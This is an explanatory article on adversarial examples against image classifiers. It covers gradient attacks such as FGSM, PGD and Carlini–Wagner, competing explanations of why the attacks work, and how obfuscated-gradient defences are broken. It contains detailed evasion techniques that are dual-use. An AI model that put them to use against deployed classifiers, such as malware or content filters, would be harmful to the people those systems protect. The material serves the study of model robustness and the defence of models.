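# Adversarial examples: small input changes that fool neural networks

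## What adversarial examples are and how they are computed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern, the *perturbation*, to a photograph that an image-recognition model labels correctly. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Similar attacks exist for text, audio and malware detection. Security specialists classify them as *evasion*, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as modifying a model's inputs once the model is in use. In *poisoning*, the attacker instead interferes with the model's training.

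Evasion is older than the research on deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work in 2004 on getting spam past linear filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past neural networks and other classifiers.

### Classifiers, gradients and distances

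A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image model, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through layers of simple arithmetic, whose constants (the *weights*) come from training. The last layer produces one score, called a *logit*, for each label. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the network returns the label with the highest one.

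Training uses a measure of error called the *loss*. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to each number that can vary. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels slightly so that the loss rises. The same algorithm, backpropagation, computes both gradients, so most of the attacks below need only an ordinary training setup.

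*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition. Given an image x that the classifier correctly labels c, a distance measure d, and a limit ε (epsilon), a point z is an adversarial example for x if z is a valid image, d(x, z) ≤ ε, and the classifier's top label for z is not c. The definition uses the limit ε in place of a requirement that the change be invisible, and how well this works depends on the distance measure.

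The size of a perturbation is usually measured with one of two distances. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. Some attacks use a third distance, L0, which counts how many pixels change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use all three because earlier work did, but point out that none matches human perception perfectly.

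A *threat model* specifies the limit on the input change and what the attacker wants and knows. A *targeted* attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an *untargeted* attack aims for any wrong label. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. Researchers make this generous assumption to test the worst case. All the attacks in this section were originally white-box, though other methods exist for attackers without such access.

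Research on adversarial examples often uses three datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels, with 60,000 images for training. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces that label:

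minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition just keeps the result a valid image. The first is the awkward one, because a label jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, and so offers no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that measures how far the network is from answering l:

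minimise c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalised. It has to be low enough for the label to change, but if it is too low, r may be larger than necessary. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and searched over c for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation and the true smallest perturbation may be smaller than the one found.

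Szegedy and colleagues displayed randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled correctly before a small change and labelled "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and a network can pass a test with heavy random noise even though adversarial examples lie very close to every image in the test.

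Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, a property now known as *transferability*, so they don't depend only on accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST models of different designs and got uneven results. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Larger Gaussian noise caused no errors on either network, so the size of the perturbations doesn't explain these errors. The evidence for transfer was weaker for one heavily constrained linear model, which misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images and only slightly more of the examples made for most of the other models.

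For a stricter test, the researchers split the MNIST training images into two separate halves of 30,000. Networks A and B, which differed in size, were trained on the first half, and network C, built like A, was trained on the second. The first figure in each cell below is the error rate when the perturbation was as small as possible (distortion about 0.06). The second is the error rate after the same perturbation was scaled up to a distortion of 0.1.

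| Examples made for | Errors on A | Errors on B | Errors on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| B (first half) | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C (second half) | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| None (random noise) | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations barely transfer to a network trained on different data, which misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.4% of images with added noise. This is not very surprising, because the search stops as soon as the image crosses the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Pushing the images moderately further in the same direction raised the rate to 43%, so networks trained on entirely different images share much of the weakness that the perturbations exploit.

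### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS attack needs many passes through the network for each image, and a search over c on top. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up precision for speed. Close to the image x, a straight-line approximation of the loss J is

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where y is the correct label, η is the perturbation, and gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε, an L∞ limit. Each term in the sum involves one pixel only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive, raise the pixel by ε; where it is negative, lower it by ε. The size of gᵢ makes no difference to the choice, only its sign does, and the best single step is

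x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

with ∇ₓJ standing for the whole gradient. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. With thousands of pixels this can be large even when ε is tiny, and Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on that fact.

The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the linear approximation is exact, so the step is the most damaging one possible. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a step of ε = 0.25.

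For deep networks the step is only a guess, but it often works. In the paper's most famous picture, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after a step of ε = 0.007. That is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to its own numerical scale. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong. A maxout network, which was a stronger type of model at the time, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

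The shift of 0.25 used on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. But the distortion is about four times what Szegedy and colleagues needed. The method also does much worse when the attacker wants a specific label. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with randomly chosen targets, a single step reached the target for 42% of MNIST images and only 2% of ImageNet images, whatever the size of ε. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues refined the method by taking several smaller steps, which raised these rates to 100% and 99%.

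### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the many-step version the form that became the standard attack. This form is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), although the attacker increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending on its negative.

The allowed images form a box around x, in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value. The attack starts at a random point in the box. It computes the gradient there and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a pixel has now left the box, the attack sets it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the projection. Then it computes a fresh gradient at the new point and goes round again:

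xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection and L the loss. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step of size ε from x itself. What the extra steps buy is a corrected direction each time the loss bends away from the straight line. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 inside a box of ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, they used steps of 2 inside a box of ε = 8. Against a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated along the way), the single step left 56.1% of images correctly classified, and 20 steps of PGD left 45.8%.

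Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so a failed attack might only mean an unlucky starting point. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed changes, but for any one image the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks.

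The experiment is good evidence that PGD reaches a similar loss wherever it starts. The starting point does have some effect on whether the attack succeeds. On Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, presumably because a small difference in loss is enough to change the classification of a borderline image. They also acknowledge that the runs cannot rule out isolated peaks in the loss that gradient methods seldom reach.

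All 100,000 runs climb the same loss, so they can give similar results and all miss adversarial examples that an attack on another loss would find, a limitation that more restarts would not have revealed. Croce and Hein identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as weak points of PGD and built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For Mądry and colleagues' networks, it fell only slightly, from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST, where the gradient-free attack was the strongest of the four. Another group's CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% when the attack climbed the cross-entropy loss and 0% when it climbed a different loss. So the conjecture roughly held for the networks it was based on, but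 it fails badly as a general rule for judging defences by PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack and defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner had run into the same trouble with the cross-entropy earlier, in 2016. Their attack returns to the question of the smallest perturbation and changes what the optimiser works on. For a target label t, the L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

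Here δ is the perturbation and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score before softmax. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. If these are 8 and 3, then f is 5, and closing the gap lowers f. Once the target is ahead, f is negative and keeps falling until the target leads by κ (kappa), after which a larger lead no longer lowers it. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ makes the network misclassify the input more confidently but requires a larger perturbation.

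The constant c controls the trade-off between making the attack succeed and keeping the change small. It multiplies the success term here, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used it to multiply the size term. In the MNIST tests, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, and values above 1 always did but made the changes larger than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, it optimises a substitute variable w and sets x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w.

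Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. With cross-entropy, until then the most common choice, the average perturbation on MNIST was about a quarter longer than with the logit difference. They attribute this to the softmax. The gradient of its output is tiny near the original image, so c must be very large for the search to make progress. Farther away, the gradient grows so fast that the same c makes the f term far outweigh the penalty on perturbation size. On ordinary networks, their attacks produced the chosen label for every image tested. On ImageNet, they could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

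The main test case was *defensive distillation*, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a "temperature" T before taking exponentials, so a high T gives flatter probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image, perhaps 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. A second network of the same size then learns from these soft labels at the same temperature and is used at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that soft labels carry more information than labels that name only the class, and that they produce a smoother function, whose output changes little when the input does. Their measurements seemed to support this. The success rate of an attack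 that alters a few pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and the gradients that attackers use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

The distilled network resisted attacks only because its gradients were so small. Training divides the second network's logits by the temperature, T = 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. In use, T = 1, so the logits stay that large. A logit gap of 5 gives the second most likely label e⁻⁵ times the probability of the most likely one, a little under 1%. A gap of 500 gives it e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times that probability, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with the gradient. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in and stays at the original image. But multiplying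 all the logits by 100 doesn't change which of them is largest, so it doesn't move the boundaries between labels away from the images.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner fixed the earlier attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. Their full attack doesn't need the division, since it uses the logits directly instead of the softmax output. It succeeded on 100% of images under all three distance measures. For randomly chosen targets, distillation increased the necessary L2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The temperature, which was supposed to provide the protection, had no visible effect. Between T = 1 and T = 100, its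 correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found was −0.05.

The fast gradient sign method still fails against distilled networks even when the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why.

They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ set high, and fed them to the distilled one. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all such examples transferred once κ reached about 20. For the distilled network, they all transferred once κ reached 40. This agrees with what Szegedy and colleagues found by enlarging their perturbations, that an example well past one network's boundary is much more likely to cross another's.

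## Why small changes fool neural networks

Early experiments found that a faint perturbation in the right direction changes a network's label when much stronger random noise doesn't, and that the same perturbation often fools a second network trained on different images. Researchers have proposed many explanations for these two results, three of them with detailed measurements. The three focus on the arithmetic inside networks, the data, and the shape of the region of images that a network assigns to each class. They overlap, and more than one can be true.

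### Linearity: many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A typical ImageNet network takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by ε = 0.007. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the rest, each change adds 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 to the output. The total shift is 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so the typical shift is 388 × 0.00007, or about 0.03.

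If the output is a logit, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of that label by about 36,000, while a shift of 0.03 raises them by 3%. In general, the aligned shift is εmn for n inputs with average weight size m, so it grows with the number of inputs.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks stay linear enough for small input changes to add up in the same way. The success of their one-step attack supports this. They also moved an image steadily along the attack direction and found that the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets. By contrast, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near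 a stored prototype, got 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

The linear account holds that adversarial examples transfer because all networks trained on a task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so the same directions of change fool them all. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its last step. When both models were wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

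In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that the mechanism works in at least one kind of deep network. They study convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Their networks are untrained, with random weights and a single output whose sign gives one of two labels. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limited growth in width from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function (the non-linear step in each layer), which excludes the widely used ReLU function but allows smooth versions of it. For any given input with bounded values, one gradient step of bounded length flips the label with probability at least 95%. If the input has d numbers, most of them well away from zero, the step is 1/√d of the input's own length, up to a constant factor, which is essentially the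 shortest distance possible.

The proof resembles the linear argument. With high probability, the output is no larger than some constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which takes it past zero. A more technical argument then replaces the gradual path with a single step. So a network can be vulnerable before any training. But an untrained network's labels are meaningless, and training could lengthen or shorten the distance needed to change the output's sign.

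There is good evidence that linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers have not been more robust. Attacks that take many steps also beat one-step attacks, which would not happen if the loss were linear.

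The sum in the example also leaves out that an ordinary image produces its score by adding up many small contributions, so the score can grow with the number of inputs just as the attack does. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task like this, in which a classifier must tell all-black from all-white squares the size of CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. High dimension and linearity therefore don't make a classifier easy to fool when every pixel gives strong evidence for the label. The linear account doesn't explain why training on real photographs produces weights that let tiny changes outweigh the visible content.

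### Non-robust features: patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the tiny changes carry real information about the label. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so it tends to indicate the right class. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A *useful non-robust feature* helps on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

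Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (each class goes to the next one on the list).
3. Use PGD to perturb the image, within an L2 limit of 0.5, until the network gives it the target label.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target label. A person sees a dog labelled "frog".
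5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new one should learn nothing useful about real images. Under the fixed rule it should do worse than guessing, because every visible dog in its training set has the label "frog". These are the accuracies on ordinary test images, with a second dataset that groups ImageNet animals into nine classes:

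| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels from the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The lowest CIFAR-10 figure is the strongest evidence, because that network was trained on images with a visible pattern that always indicated the wrong answer, yet it still learned enough from the perturbations to classify ordinary images. The random version is weaker evidence because, as Gabriel Goh noted, the attack can shift a robust feature slightly towards the target, and when labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even that slight link. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule excludes this explanation, because under that rule the robust features strongly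 indicate the wrong label.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network merely copies the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies features, but point out that copying useless features wouldn't produce good accuracy on new images.

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

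### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. His method attacks one CIFAR-10 network, at each step avoiding changes that would also mislead ten others trained separately. With ε = 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and transferred to a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time.

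Nakkiran then repeated the retraining experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on the non-transferring examples reached 2.5%, far below random guessing. The second network had learned what a person would learn from the mislabelled set, that things shaped like dogs get the label after "dog" on the list.

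The black and white squares show one cause of such "bugs". Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 squares, 10% of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image, though the same network had been robust after one pass through the data. The task itself didn't require a decision boundary so close to the images, but to fit the mislabelled squares, the network had to bend its boundary sharply around individual examples, which brought it close to the others too.

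Engstrom and colleagues accept the result, but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that fixing bugs would not eliminate the problem. They also take the failure to transfer as support for their view, since the examples without features are exactly the ones that do not fool other networks. Nakkiran's other objection is harder to dismiss. Every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by finding them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments are more specific than their definition. The retraining result is therefore the main evidence for their view.

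How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output on each image before and after the attack. They scaled the difference so that 0 means the output did not change and 1 means it changed as much as it differs between real images from the two classes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful PGD examples scored below 0.1 at ε = 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. PGD therefore almost always finds features at the usual limit of 8/255, although Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist and can be found by searching for them.

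The bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training, and about 86% of the non-transferring examples went back to their correct label. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss, removed many of the bugs but left the features as easy to manipulate as before. This is good evidence for two separate weaknesses. But the score measures reliance on features by transfer to sibling networks, so it isn't independent evidence that features cause transfer.

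In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the features are properties of the data at all. They built images that kept only the features an ordinary, label-trained network uses, then trained other networks on these images with three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned, as a fraction of what it learned from normal images. Across all four methods, including ordinary training, the lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

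Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their conclusion is compatible with the retraining result, which concerned training with labels. But it narrows the explanation of transfer, because two networks seem to need similar training objectives, as well as similar data, for adversarial examples to transfer between them.

They also dispute a second finding by Ilyas and colleagues, who used an adversarially trained network to build a dataset of mostly robust features and found that ordinary training on it gave some robustness. Little of that robustness remains under stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 2.0% at ε = 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues take such gaps to mean that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead suggest that the new network rebuilds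 non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. Most successful attacks on it also changed the outputs of its sibling networks, which favours their explanation.

### Geometry: class regions that extend in almost every direction

For the third account, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider every input to which a network assigns more than 90% probability of belonging to a class. To sample these inputs, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%. For a standard network, the resulting images still look like noise, even though the network classifies them as cats or trucks with high confidence.

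They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the *participation ratio* is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 numbers, the ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

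Points tend to lie closer to a region that extends in almost every direction than to one that extends in only a few. Salvatore and colleagues show this with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the expected squared distance to an ellipsoid with few dimensions is about 3,072/6 = 512, the same as between two random points. If d = 3,060, the missing dimensions add only 2. The ellipsoid's limited size adds more, and in their example the total for a full-dimensional ellipsoid is about 50. Adversarial perturbations are much smaller, since changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The toy model shows that the distance shrinks as the region gains dimensions, but it doesn't explain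 why adversarial examples are as close as they are.

Under this account, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from a standard one to some of the most robust available, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. Random noise was also farther from the class region in networks with a lower ratio. Both patterns held on ImageNet.

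This correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension. Adversarial training pushes class boundaries away from the training images, which could lower the ratio as a side effect. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional class regions and then attack it.

The sampling method makes the link harder to interpret. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the final images are still almost pure noise, and their ratio is bound to be close to 3,072. A robust network requires a larger change, which replaces more of the noise, so the ratio and the distance partly measure the same thing. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from real photographs, and the results closely followed those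 from noise. That supports their claim about distance, but 3,060 still describes the region as reached from noise. In the strict mathematical sense, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change to an image with 95% confidence leaves it above 90%. The ratio is better read as a measure of how evenly the samples are spread.

Dimension alone also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks could have equally high-dimensional "cat" regions in different places, so an example in one region could fall outside the other. The shared features that Ilyas and colleagues describe would be a reason for the regions to overlap.

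### Robust networks and human perception

If ordinary networks fail because they use patterns that people ignore, robust networks should rely more on the patterns that people use, and to some extent they do. In the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues sampled, a few classes with ratios of roughly 80 to 140 produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from noise. Several studies, including one by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in 2023, found that images optimised to control the responses of adversarially trained networks also affect human judgements, so a perturbation that misleads a robust network can mislead a person too.

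But shared sensitivities don't guarantee shared categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of networks drawn from four ImageNet networks adversarially trained for ε = 4/255. For each pair, they searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each image.

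On the images made to target it, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance. The average of 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given answer. But a network with human-like categories would have scored above that average, and none of the four clearly did.

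Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure of the gap because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones. Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which specifies a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images. Farther out, people still give consistent answers, but the objective does not directly determine the boundaries between categories.

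## Defences: how they are tested, trained and proved

One successful attack refutes a defence, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method. Defensive distillation looked strong only because it shrank the gradients that its designers' test attack relied on. Many later defences failed in the same way.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this fault *obfuscated gradients* and found three forms of it. A defence has the fault if its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist.

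- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness. If a defence randomly crops each image, the gradient differs from one run to the next, and a single run can mislead the attacker.
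- *Exploding and vanishing gradients* occur in defences that run a network in a loop and feed each result into the next round. Over so many steps, the gradient can become enormous or shrink to nothing.

Some test results suggest that the attack is not working properly. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should succeed more often than a black-box attack, which has less information. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger ε should make attacks succeed more often, and with no limit on ε they should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every such failure.

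They also showed how to attack each kind of defence. Suppose a defence first cleans up the image with a function g and then applies an ordinary network f. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker therefore runs the image forward through the real g and f, but leaves g out when computing the gradient:

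∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds adversarial examples. If a component does more than clean up the image, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation, again only when computing the gradient. Using the approximation in the forward pass too worked much worse or not at all. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

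An attacker facing a randomised defence computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An attacker facing a defence that processes the image in a loop searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they don't need to compute a gradient through it.

Athalye and colleagues tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper set for the attacker. The six had a robust accuracy of 9% or less when used on their own, and the seventh, an MNIST defence, had 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry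 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust accuracy of 47%, about what its designers had reported.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

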